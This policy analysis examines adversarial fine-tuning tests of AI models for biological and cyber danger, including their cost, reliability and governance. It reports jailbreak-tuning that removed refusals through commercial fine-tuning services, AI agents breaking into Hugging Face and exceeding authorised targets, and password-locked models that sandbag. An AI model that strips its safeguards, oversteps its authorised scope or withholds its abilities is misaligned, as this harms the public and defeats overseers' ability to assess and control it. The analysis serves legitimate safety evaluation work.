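How much a pass should reassure an authority depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that a capable attacker could push it past the threshold. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 60 of those pass. The other 800 are safe and 720 of them pass. So 60 of the 780 models that pass, or about 7.7%, are dangerous.

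The general formula, with p for the initial probability, d for the share of dangerous models the test catches and f for the share of safe models it wrongly flags, is

P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If p stays at 20% and f at 10%, the result changes with detection power as follows.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
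|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 12.2% |
| 70% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

In the top row, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so the authority learns nothing from a pass. False alarms affect what a pass means much less. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of safe models instead of 10%, the chance that a passed model is dangerous would rise only from 7.7% to 9.7%, although the authority would refuse many more safe models.

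The starting probability matters a great deal. If the authority had put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50%, a pass on the same test would leave a 25% chance. A starting probability of 50% might apply to a model much more capable than its predecessor, or one whose predecessor had nearly failed.

A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If two independent tests each caught 70% of dangerous models, a model passing both would bring the 20% down to about 2.7%. If both teams used the same training data and methods, they would tend to miss the same models, and the second pass would add little. Che and colleagues found signs of such overlap between attacks, with three underlying patterns accounting for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked on different models. An authority would probably learn more from a second team with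 different experts and data than from the same team running more attacks of the same kind.

The estimate can also become outdated. Suppose that one in ten of the 720 safe models that passed later became dangerous because of new tools. The number of dangerous models among the 780 would rise from 60 to 132, or about 17%, which is close to the 20% the authority started with. The test could lose most of its value in this way even if it had originally worked as intended.

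Nobody knows how reliably an adversarial fine-tuning test detects what a model could be made to do. To measure this, researchers would need models whose worst case they already knew. They could approximate this by training a skill into a model, hiding it, and counting how often a testing team found it. Such an experiment would not measure how well testers anticipate new skills that an attacker might add.

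### From written answers to laboratory work

In the example, a model counts as dangerous if attackers could get it to score above a test threshold. A score above the threshold may not lead to harm, since a model may answer questions like an expert without enabling its user to do an expert's work.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI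 and had their safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was well within what chance could produce. The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively.

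AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, in 21 cases out of 22. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

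The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the whole sequence. Because so few people completed the sequence, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

Access to o3 and similar models did not measurably help beginners finish the laboratory sequence, even though o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The transcripts suggest some reasons. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognise such errors. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI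 model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says about tests in general that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a complete laboratory procedure.

An authority should be careful about using the trial to approve a more capable model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They studied beginners, but a trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Nobody had retrained the models for the task, and newer models make fewer errors. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. However, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

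### Information as one step of many

Completing a laboratory procedure is only part of carrying out an attack. Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that the risk is hard to test from beginning to end, so researchers measure parts of it separately. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), Crimson Flare similarly found in a report that altered models could make some stages easier, but that an attacker would still need equipment, practical knowledge and specialised skills.

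The other steps keep the absolute probability of an attack low, but they do not make the model's contribution unimportant. If every step has to succeed, the chance of the whole is the product of the chances at each step:

P(attack succeeds) = P(information) × P(materials) × P(production) × P(release),

where each probability assumes success at the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the last three is 10%. If a model raises the chance of getting adequate information from 30% to 90%, the total rises from 0.03% to 0.09%. The risk remains small, but it has tripled. Help at several steps would multiply, so a model that also doubled the chance of successful production would raise the total sixfold. A test made up only of knowledge questions could miss that second effect.

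The product also shows why other safeguards affect what a test result means. If companies that make DNA to order screened customers reliably, the same model would enable fewer attacks. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that work together, including controls on dangerous information, screening of orders for biological materials, monitoring of AI use and faster response to outbreaks. It expects restrictions on materials and information to work best against individuals with few resources. States and well-funded groups are harder to stop, and the risk of getting caught may deter them more than missing information would. Refusing to approve a model would therefore probably do most to hinder people who have some skill but lack the experts and private data of a state programme.

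### Computer intrusion has fewer physical steps

The argument about a long pathway is much weaker in cybersecurity. An intruder needs no cell cultures or restricted materials, and a program that works against one computer may work against thousands of others. An AI agent can also carry out the attack itself, whereas in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were far more capable than gpt-oss, but the incident shows that a model with the skill to break into computers can need few further steps to do it.

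Cyber tests can also come closer to the harmful act than biology questions do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack from it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% overall in the assessment, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A score on a test like ExploitBench predicts misuse more directly than a score on written virology questions, because there are fewer steps between the test and the harm.

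Even with a capable model, an attacker still has to find a worthwhile target, avoid detection and profit from the break-in. A model that is good at single steps may also be unable to carry out a full intrusion, as the results of retrained gpt-oss on simulated networks showed.

Defenders can use the same skills, which makes the net harm harder to predict. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on Claude and other advanced closed-weight models blocked some of its work because they misclassified it as an attack. According to CBS News, the company turned to open-weight models instead. An authority that blocked a model's release because of its hacking score would have to weigh the attacks this prevented against the defensive uses lost, and the test score doesn't measure either of them.

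## What would the requirement cost?

A full reinforcement-learning study of a frontier model would probably cost ten million dollars or several times that, a small part of what its developer spends on training. Much of that cost would be the same for a small model, so a university or young company could spend more on the required tests than it did on training. The tests also carry a risk, because the testers create a more dangerous model than the one they started with.

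OpenAI does not appear to have published the cost of its gpt-oss study. The seven-figure sum in the paper is a hypothetical attacker's computing budget. An estimate therefore has to start from the separate costs of computing, expert-made data, staff, time and security.

### What cheap and expensive tests can reveal

| Test | What testers need | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
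| Removing refusals | A few dozen examples and probably a few days of one engineer's time | Knowledge the model has but refuses to share | Knowledge the developer filtered out, and skill that practice would add |
| Further training on existing text | A collection of suitable documents; under $100 of computing in published experiments on small models | Knowledge that filtering or unlearning suppressed | Skill that nobody has written down |
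| Full reinforcement-learning study | Hundreds or thousands of practice tasks, software to train on them, and months of expert work | How much skill one team could add | What a team with better tasks could add |

For gpt-oss, the expensive part of the study mainly confirmed that practice added little once the model had a browser and no longer refused requests. An authority could not have known this beforehand. The full study is most useful when a model's developer has done little reinforcement learning in the hazardous field, because practice is then likely to add more.

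### What expert-made tasks cost

A reinforcement-learning task consists of an instruction and an automatic grader that decides whether the model has succeeded. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked 18 people who build or use such tasks how much a task costs. Most prices fell between $200 and $2,000, but a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay roughly four to five times more, and a set of hazardous biology tasks would need terms at least that strict. These prices are for ordinary commercial work such as coding and spreadsheets, and nobody appears to have published prices for weapons-related tasks.

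People interviewed by Barber and Denain said that quality control is harder than finding experts. Reviewers sometimes discard about half the work. When OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench, scientists submitted more than 100 laboratory procedures and the researchers kept 52, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. If testers paid $2,000 for each task and discarded half, a usable task would cost $4,000.

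Poor tasks can also make a model look safer than it is. Models often find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work. A model that learns such a trick during the test gains no real skill, and the testers may conclude that there was little skill to gain. Training also works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task set built for one gate may be too easy for the more capable model at the next.

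### A worked example for one gate

Suppose an authority requires a full study in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. The testers commission 1,000 tasks in each field at $2,000 a task. They do five training runs per field to try different settings and check that the result doesn't depend on chance. These numbers are hypothetical.

The price of computing comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

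64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480 per task in each run.

Mechanize's figure may be too high, because the company sells training tasks and argues that cheap ones waste expensive computing. A developer using its own chips would probably pay less.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 fields × 1,000 tasks × $2,000 | $4.0 million |
| Computing | 2 fields × 5 runs × 1,000 tasks × $480 | $4.8 million |
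| Staff | 20 people × 3 months, at $600,000 a year each | $3.0 million |
| Secure facility | assumed | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$12.8 million** |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, a 2025 model, using 246 million hours of H100 chip time at about $2 an hour. The test would add 2.6% to that. Epoch AI's estimate relies on vague statements by xAI. Newer models may have cost more, but in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

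The share is even smaller when measured against a developer's total research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing budgets at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took most of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $12.8 million about every three hours.

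The total depends heavily on how ambitious the test is. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Total | Share of Grok 4's training cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.8 million | 2.6% |
| 250 tasks per field instead of 1,000 | $6.2 million | 1.3% |
| Twice the staff cost | $15.8 million | 3.2% |
| 20 runs per field instead of 5 | $27.2 million | 5.6% |
| $2,400 of computing per task and run instead of $480 | $32.0 million | 6.5% |
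| $20,000 per task instead of $2,000 | $48.8 million | 10% |
| 10,000 tasks per field instead of 1,000 | $92.0 million | 19% |

The number of tasks affects the total cost most, because someone has to write each task and the model has to practise on it in every run. The smallest case is close to OpenAI's work in cybersecurity, which used 264 puzzles. The higher computing price would apply if attempts became five times longer, as Mechanize expects them to in a year. The staff figure may be low, though doubling it makes little difference to the total. Staff make up 23% of the cost here, whereas Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

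With 10,000 tasks per field at $20,000 each, testing would cost $452 million, nearly as much as training Grok 4. An authority therefore has to decide how much testers must spend and add a safety margin for better-funded attackers, rather than just demand a worst-case test.

### Intermediate versions and delay

A developer saves many checkpoints during a long training run and may release several updates afterwards. If the authority required a full study of each, the testers could reuse the tasks and the facility but would have to repeat the computing. Assuming $1 million of extra staff time for each repeat, an additional version would cost $5.8 million, and ten versions would cost

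$12.8 million + 9 × $5.8 million = $65 million,

or 13% of Grok 4's training cost. Removing refusals from the first nine versions and retraining only the last would be far cheaper. At $50,000 for each quick test, the total would be about $13.3 million. This works if practice adds about as much to the last version as it would have added to the others, which the testers could check by fully retraining one earlier version as well.

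One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already varies the effort in a similar way. It matches the tests to the access attackers are likely to have, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights the developer will release. It also treats the result of each round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and provides for reassessment as techniques improve. A budget for only one test before approval would leave out the reassessments.

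Waiting could cost more than testing. If 200,000 chips reserved for a developer's next training run stood idle for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour, the developer would lose $288 million, more than twenty times the testing bill in the example. Developers would usually use the chips for other work, such as serving customers, although a halt on training would limit their choices. The authority could shorten the wait by having experts write most of the tasks while the model is still in training. The testers would then only need to adjust the difficulty and run the study when the model was ready.

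### Guarding the retrained model

Anyone who stole the retrained copy would have the result of the testers' work without needing their expertise or software. A thief could also use the tasks to train another model. Testers would have to keep the copy and the tasks on isolated machines, limit and record access, and delete the copy when they no longer needed it. Deleting it immediately would prevent anyone from checking a disputed score, so an authority might keep one encrypted copy until the developer's deadline to appeal had passed.

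Developers have published little that an authority could use as a standard for handling retrained models. OpenAI did not release its retrained weights, but it does not appear to have said how it guarded them or whether it destroyed them. The Apertus project gave outside evaluators copies of its models with refusals removed. This added little danger, because anyone can make such copies from the public weights. A copy with new skills in a hazardous field would need much stricter handling.

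The retrained model may also cause harm during the test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a copy of Astra retrained to break into computers might, since the training could weaken whatever kept the original within bounds. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in which AI agents attempted exploits on the organisation's website during a third-party test. A cyber study therefore needs a closed network, which makes web browsing harder to include. Testers could supply stored copies of relevant pages, but an attacker with the whole internet might find something the testers left out.

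### Publishing the method

Publishing a method would help other testers but could also help attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names dangerous-capability assessment as an area where countries could cooperate, but warns that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. OpenAI's researchers published only an outline and judged that, at that level of detail, the benefits of openness outweighed the risk.

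Attackers can learn even from an outline where to spend their money, for example on better browsing for biology but not for computer intrusion. But if developers kept everything secret, the public could not tell a thorough test from a careless one. An authority could read the full method and inspect the tasks in confidence, then publish the scores, the retraining budget, the number of tasks and runs, and its reasons for the decision. Outsiders could at least see from the test's size how hard the testers had tried, and attackers would learn little from it.

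### Who could run the test

The developer is usually best equipped to retrain its own model, but it also benefits from a low score. It could use weak tasks, stop training early or assign inexperienced staff, and the result would look the same as if better training would have added little. Even an honest team with a release date has little reason to keep trying to raise the score when a higher one would delay the release. A willing developer can also retrain only so many models. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they lacked the capacity to retrain every model they used for comparison.

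Outside evaluators have fewer reasons to stop early but much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, though the developer may let them do this with checkpoints or a version of the model with its refusals removed. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word. White-box access gives them all of the model's internals and lets them choose the loss function, the formula that determines how training changes the weights.

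Charnock and colleagues read the European code of practice as treating black-box access as the minimum and grey-box access as the state of the art. Companies have occasionally allowed supervised fine-tuning on outsiders' data, but no outside evaluator appears to have had white-box access to a closed-weight model. Supervised fine-tuning is enough to remove refusals or restore filtered knowledge, but a full study also needs to reward successful attempts, which a service that accepts only worked examples does not allow.

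Evaluators also get too little time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new methods, build their own tools or rerun failed tests. OpenAI limited what its reviewers could propose in 2025 to 14 business days, which is also less than the code's period. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators measured.

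Developers have reasons for caution. Evaluators could use the probabilities a model returns to work out parts of its design, carry knowledge from one company to a competitor, or leak the examples they used to defeat the model's safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use a copy of the model with its refusals removed for an attack. Supervising visitors also takes time from staff with the necessary security experience, who may be few. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks well enough to offer grey-box access now. Their account is based on public information, so it may miss evaluators who already have better access under confidential agreements.

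Hosted testing would keep the weights on the developer's machines. Evaluators would upload tasks and graders, the developer's software would run the training, and the evaluators would query the resulting model. The developer could not easily weaken the tasks, but it could still see them, which is a problem if the authority wants to reuse them or if they contain hazardous details. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from its owner, could keep each side's material private. But they are still cumbersome, and Charnock and colleagues doubt that such tools are efficient enough yet for very large computations.

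Evaluators could instead work at the developer's offices on machines without an outside connection, or government staff could watch the developer's own team and inspect its records. Watching costs less, but an observer can more easily confirm that a training run took place than that it was a serious attempt. The authority could improve the incentives by paying an outside team a bonus for beating the developer's score. For the most capable models, it might require the developer to give a government laboratory a copy of the weights. That would give the testers the most independence, but someone could then steal the model from the laboratory as well as from the developer.

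### Small and academic developers

The test looks cheap in this example because Grok 4 was so expensive to train. Using data to July 2026, Poleg calculates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. But a staged restart would begin with much smaller runs. The chip time to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, a third as much as the test. A smaller model is cheaper to run and retrain, but even if computing were free, the tasks, staff and facility would cost $8 million, nearly twice as much as the training.

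The expense would be noticeable for companies of moderate size. Denain and Wu report research computing budgets of $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each covering roughly a year. One full study would take 9% of MiniMax's budget and 6% of Z.ai's. A company with MiniMax's budget would spend more than a third of it on testing if it released four models a year and had to test each from scratch.

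The rule could be prohibitively expensive for academic groups. Training each model in O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtering took about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate, enough to require approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That much computing costs about $23,000 at Grok 4's price per operation. The full test would cost more than 500 times as much, even though the model is small and unlikely to be dangerous.

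A shared testing service would spread the fixed costs. If 20 developers used one task library and one secure facility, each would pay $250,000 for those items instead of the $5 million in the example. The service could also employ people who retrain models for a living, which few universities could afford, and it would have no product of its own to release. But a shared library would be a valuable target for thieves, and a gap in it would affect every test. Developers might also learn what the tasks contain and train their models to do badly on them. The service would therefore have to replace tasks regularly and sometimes bring in a team that had not seen them, which would use up part of the saving.

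An authority could also let developers choose between a cheap test with a wide margin and an expensive one with a narrow margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 and the margin added to a model's score is 10 after a full study but 25 after a test that only removes refusals. A small model that scores 30 on the cheap test passes, because 30 plus 25 is 55. The developer of a model that scores 40 would have to pay for the full study or ask the shared service to run it. Most academic models would probably need only the cheap test, if 25 points is enough to cover what retraining could add. To establish that it is enough, the authority would have to fully retrain a sample of small models at its own expense.

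## Do these tests matter if the weights stay closed?

An adversarial fine-tuning test is less informative about a closed-weight model than about an open one, because most people who might misuse a closed model cannot retrain it. The test matters more if someone steals the weights, the developer sells fine-tuning to customers, or insiders retrain the model themselves. Even without an attacker, fine-tuning is useful because it can reveal abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary tests.

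### The case against

Someone who misuses a closed-weight model has to go through the developer's service. They can write any prompt, but they cannot change the weights or turn off the developer's filters, and they lose access when the developer closes their account. If testers spend a million dollars retraining the model to get a high score, they have measured a version that no customer can use. An authority that refused approval because of that score could deny the public a useful model over a danger that exists only on the testers' machines.

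Developers also get several chances to stop misuse. Anthropic's online history of its safety policy (2026) describes four layers of protection that the company planned in October 2024. Access controls would vary with the kind of customer. Classifiers, which are AI models that sort text, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would re-examine the answers later, and a rapid response procedure would deal with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses.

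The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for a model that users access through a service. Small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse occurs, and the developer can then withdraw the model.

This argument is convincing for misuse that starts small and spreads, such as a fraud technique that criminals copy from one another. It is less convincing for a group that asks careful questions for months and attacks once. In biology, the first visible sign might be an outbreak, and the group would keep what it had learned even if the model were withdrawn. Anthropic has caught some users whose work could have supported biological weapons, so monitoring can work, but nobody knows how many such users it misses.

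The case against testing also depends on how well the developer controls the weights and access to fine-tuning. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to show that attackers are very unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from its deployed models. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that this may be "difficult or impossible" if the developer releases the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning.

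### Theft and later release

A thief who copies the weights once can retrain them like any open-weight model or publish them for others to use. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, which would stop many individuals but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as the May 2025 policy defined it, is meant to stop theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with comparable resources. In the updated *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company undertakes to maintain or improve these protections.

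Anthropic thinks the industry should do more than this. For models that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers ensure even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security, the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendation unilaterally. Its plans include "moonshot" research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it does not yet have such protection.

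OpenAI tightened its security while developing Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and additional monitoring. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, so some of that work had been done under weaker protection. Neither company appears to have published an independent test of how hard its weights are to steal, so the public evidence on laboratory security is mostly what the laboratories report about themselves.

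Even a small chance of theft can make the retrained version important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 2% chance of getting a model's weights in any year. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Suppose also that misuse through the service would cause 1 unit of harm, and that misuse of a stolen and retrained copy would cause 50. The expected harm is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 units,

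and theft accounts for 85% of it. If the yearly chance of theft were 0.2%, the total would be about 1.5 units and theft would account for a third. An adversarial fine-tuning test helps to estimate the 50 but is no help with the 2%. An authority that wants to know whether closed weights make a model safe enough needs evidence about both. The period matters too, because under a compute limit an approved model could stay worth stealing for years.

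An authority would not have to reject a model because of a high score. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model had to get stronger protection if it crossed a capability threshold or if the company could not show that it was below the threshold. An authority could likewise use a model's score after retraining to decide how securely the developer must keep the weights. This would work only if a suitable level of security existed and inspectors could check it.

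Developers may publish a closed model's weights later, perhaps when rivals have caught up and the commercial value has fallen. A test designed for a model offered as a service would not cover that decision, and by then it would also be out of date. The simplest remedy is to require a new test before publication. Some of a closed model's skill can also spread without its weights, because outsiders can train an open-weight model on its answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found this for hazardous chemistry.

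### Fine-tuning sold as a service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed-weight model. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the customer gets access to a private version. Companies buy this to teach a model their own terminology or style. It also gives outsiders some influence over the weights without giving them a copy.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers could use such services to remove a model's refusals. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, chose the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, through which customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened training data for harmful material, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

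The team got past the screening and produced versions of all the companies' models that would help with almost any harmful request. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the engineering took ten minutes. An automated judge rated the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (maximally useful). The most effective form of retraining scored 0.8 or more, while several strong attacks that changed only the prompt scored below 0.6. The researchers checked four of the OpenAI models for damage, and three did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

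Murphy and colleagues measured willingness to help, and they acknowledge that their judge could tell whether an answer was specific and convincing, but not whether it was correct or complete. They suggest that once every fine-tunable model can be made fully willing, what matters is how capable it is. They therefore urge developers to test a model's dangerous capabilities before offering it for fine-tuning, and to show that it could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. In practice, this amounts to testing closed-weight models with their refusals removed.

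The finding does not show that customers could add new hazardous skill in this way. The developer can limit how much data a customer uploads and inspect it beforehand. Because the finished copy runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can also monitor its answers and shut it down. If the service accepts only worked examples, a refusal-stripped version probably approximates what a malicious customer could get. If the service also let customers reward successful attempts, they could do something closer to what OpenAI did in its full study of gpt-oss. The budget B in the worst-case score W(B) should then be the most that the service allows one customer, or a group of accounts working together, to spend.

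All of these models are now far behind the best of late 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 date from 2024. It is unclear how the three companies responded to the finding, how they now restrict fine-tuning, or whether the same approach would still work. Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

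A developer can remove most of this risk by not offering its strongest models for fine-tuning. An authority could therefore require every developer to show evidence about its ordinary safeguards before approving deployment, and require only those that offer fine-tuning to test a retrained version as well. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy took a step in this direction by leaving headroom in the capability assessment in case someone modified a model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole and improved it, in the months after testing. Anthropic added that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

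### Retraining by insiders

A developer's employees may have what an outside attacker lacks, including the weights, training software, chips and colleagues who know how to use them. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with money and expertise but no frontier model of their own. An insider at a frontier company comes close to that description without having to steal anything.

Anthropic takes the possibility seriously in its July 2026 recommendations for the industry. Once AI systems can replace a company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. This requirement covers unauthorised modification of models and applies to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic expects meeting it to require an internal usage policy,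 divided access and close monitoring. It also plans to keep central logs of all its own critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

Anthropic took a different view in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current standard, ASL-3 security, must stop. It reasoned that the weapons threats it had in mind involve many people using unguarded models, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request is more likely to lead to this than theft is. It also reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model would not change the overall risk much. This is reasonable if harm grows mainly with the number of users. It is less reassuring if one skilled person could do great damage with a retrained copy of the model, and a fine-tuning test is the obvious way to find out whether a model is that capable.

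Insider retraining could also be hard to notice. Removing refusals or restoring filtered knowledge takes little computing. Even if it took a thousand times the computing reported for small models, the job might not stand out among the experiments a large laboratory runs every day. Monitoring the retrained model's conversations would help only if the insider ran it on a system the company watched. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Both measures make misuse harder, but the company introduced them mainly in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

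Under an international agreement, the insiders who could get access to closed weights include governments. If the United States and China each approved larger training runs under a shared compute limit, neither could stop the other from ordering a domestic developer to retrain an approved model for military or intelligence work. Keeping the weights closed would protect both countries from ordinary criminals, but it would not reassure either about the other. Each would want to know what a state could turn an approved model into with its resources. Testing only the shipped model would not show this, but a full adversarial fine-tuning study would come closer.

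These risks begin before a company offers a model to anyone. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links OpenAI's decision to strengthen safeguards throughout training to the risks of developing and testing more capable models internally. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the higher Critical level.

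### Abilities that a model does not show

Even if nobody ever attacks a model, an authority needs to know what the model can do, because it will use the test results to decide whether to permit a more capable successor. A model that withholds an ability could pass every ordinary test by scoring low. Retraining the model is one way to find out whether the low scores reflect what it can do.

Researchers have studied this with password-locked models, which they train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was an ordinary sentence asking the model to read the problem carefully. The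 locked model looked weak to anyone who did not know the password, but the researchers knew exactly how much ability it was hiding.

A few high-quality worked answers often fully restored the hidden skill. Fine-tuning on one kind of task could also unlock skills in others, even those with different passwords. A model that lacked a skill could not learn it from so few examples. A sudden improvement after a little training therefore suggests a withheld ability, while a slow rise over thousands of tasks suggests that the model is learning something new.

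Recovery was less reliable without good worked answers. Greenblatt and colleagues could often still recover the skill with reinforcement learning, but this needs occasional successes to build on. If a locked model solved a task once in 10,000 tries, a tester who allowed 128 attempts would have about a 1.3% chance of seeing a success to reinforce. The difficulty would be greatest for a model more skilled than the experts testing it, because nobody could write answers that matched its hidden ability. This concern was remote in 2024 but had become practical for written biology questions by 2026, when SecureBio was ranking OpenAI's models above all of its human experts on four biology tests.

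Testers can also look for hidden skill by adding small random changes to the weights, a method that needs no worked answers. These changes normally make a model worse, so an improvement is a warning sign. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been locked to perform poorly on WMDP questions unless given a password. Random noise consistently raised the locked model's score across five runs. When the researchers supplied the password, noise produced no detectable improvement.

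A more recent study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), set up a contest between people who hid models' abilities and people who searched for them. It used ten specially prepared models and one team of auditors, and found that training was a promising way to bring out what the models withheld. Several other methods also looked promising, including some that read a model's internal signals, but the researchers tried those only after the contest, when they already knew which models were hiding abilities.

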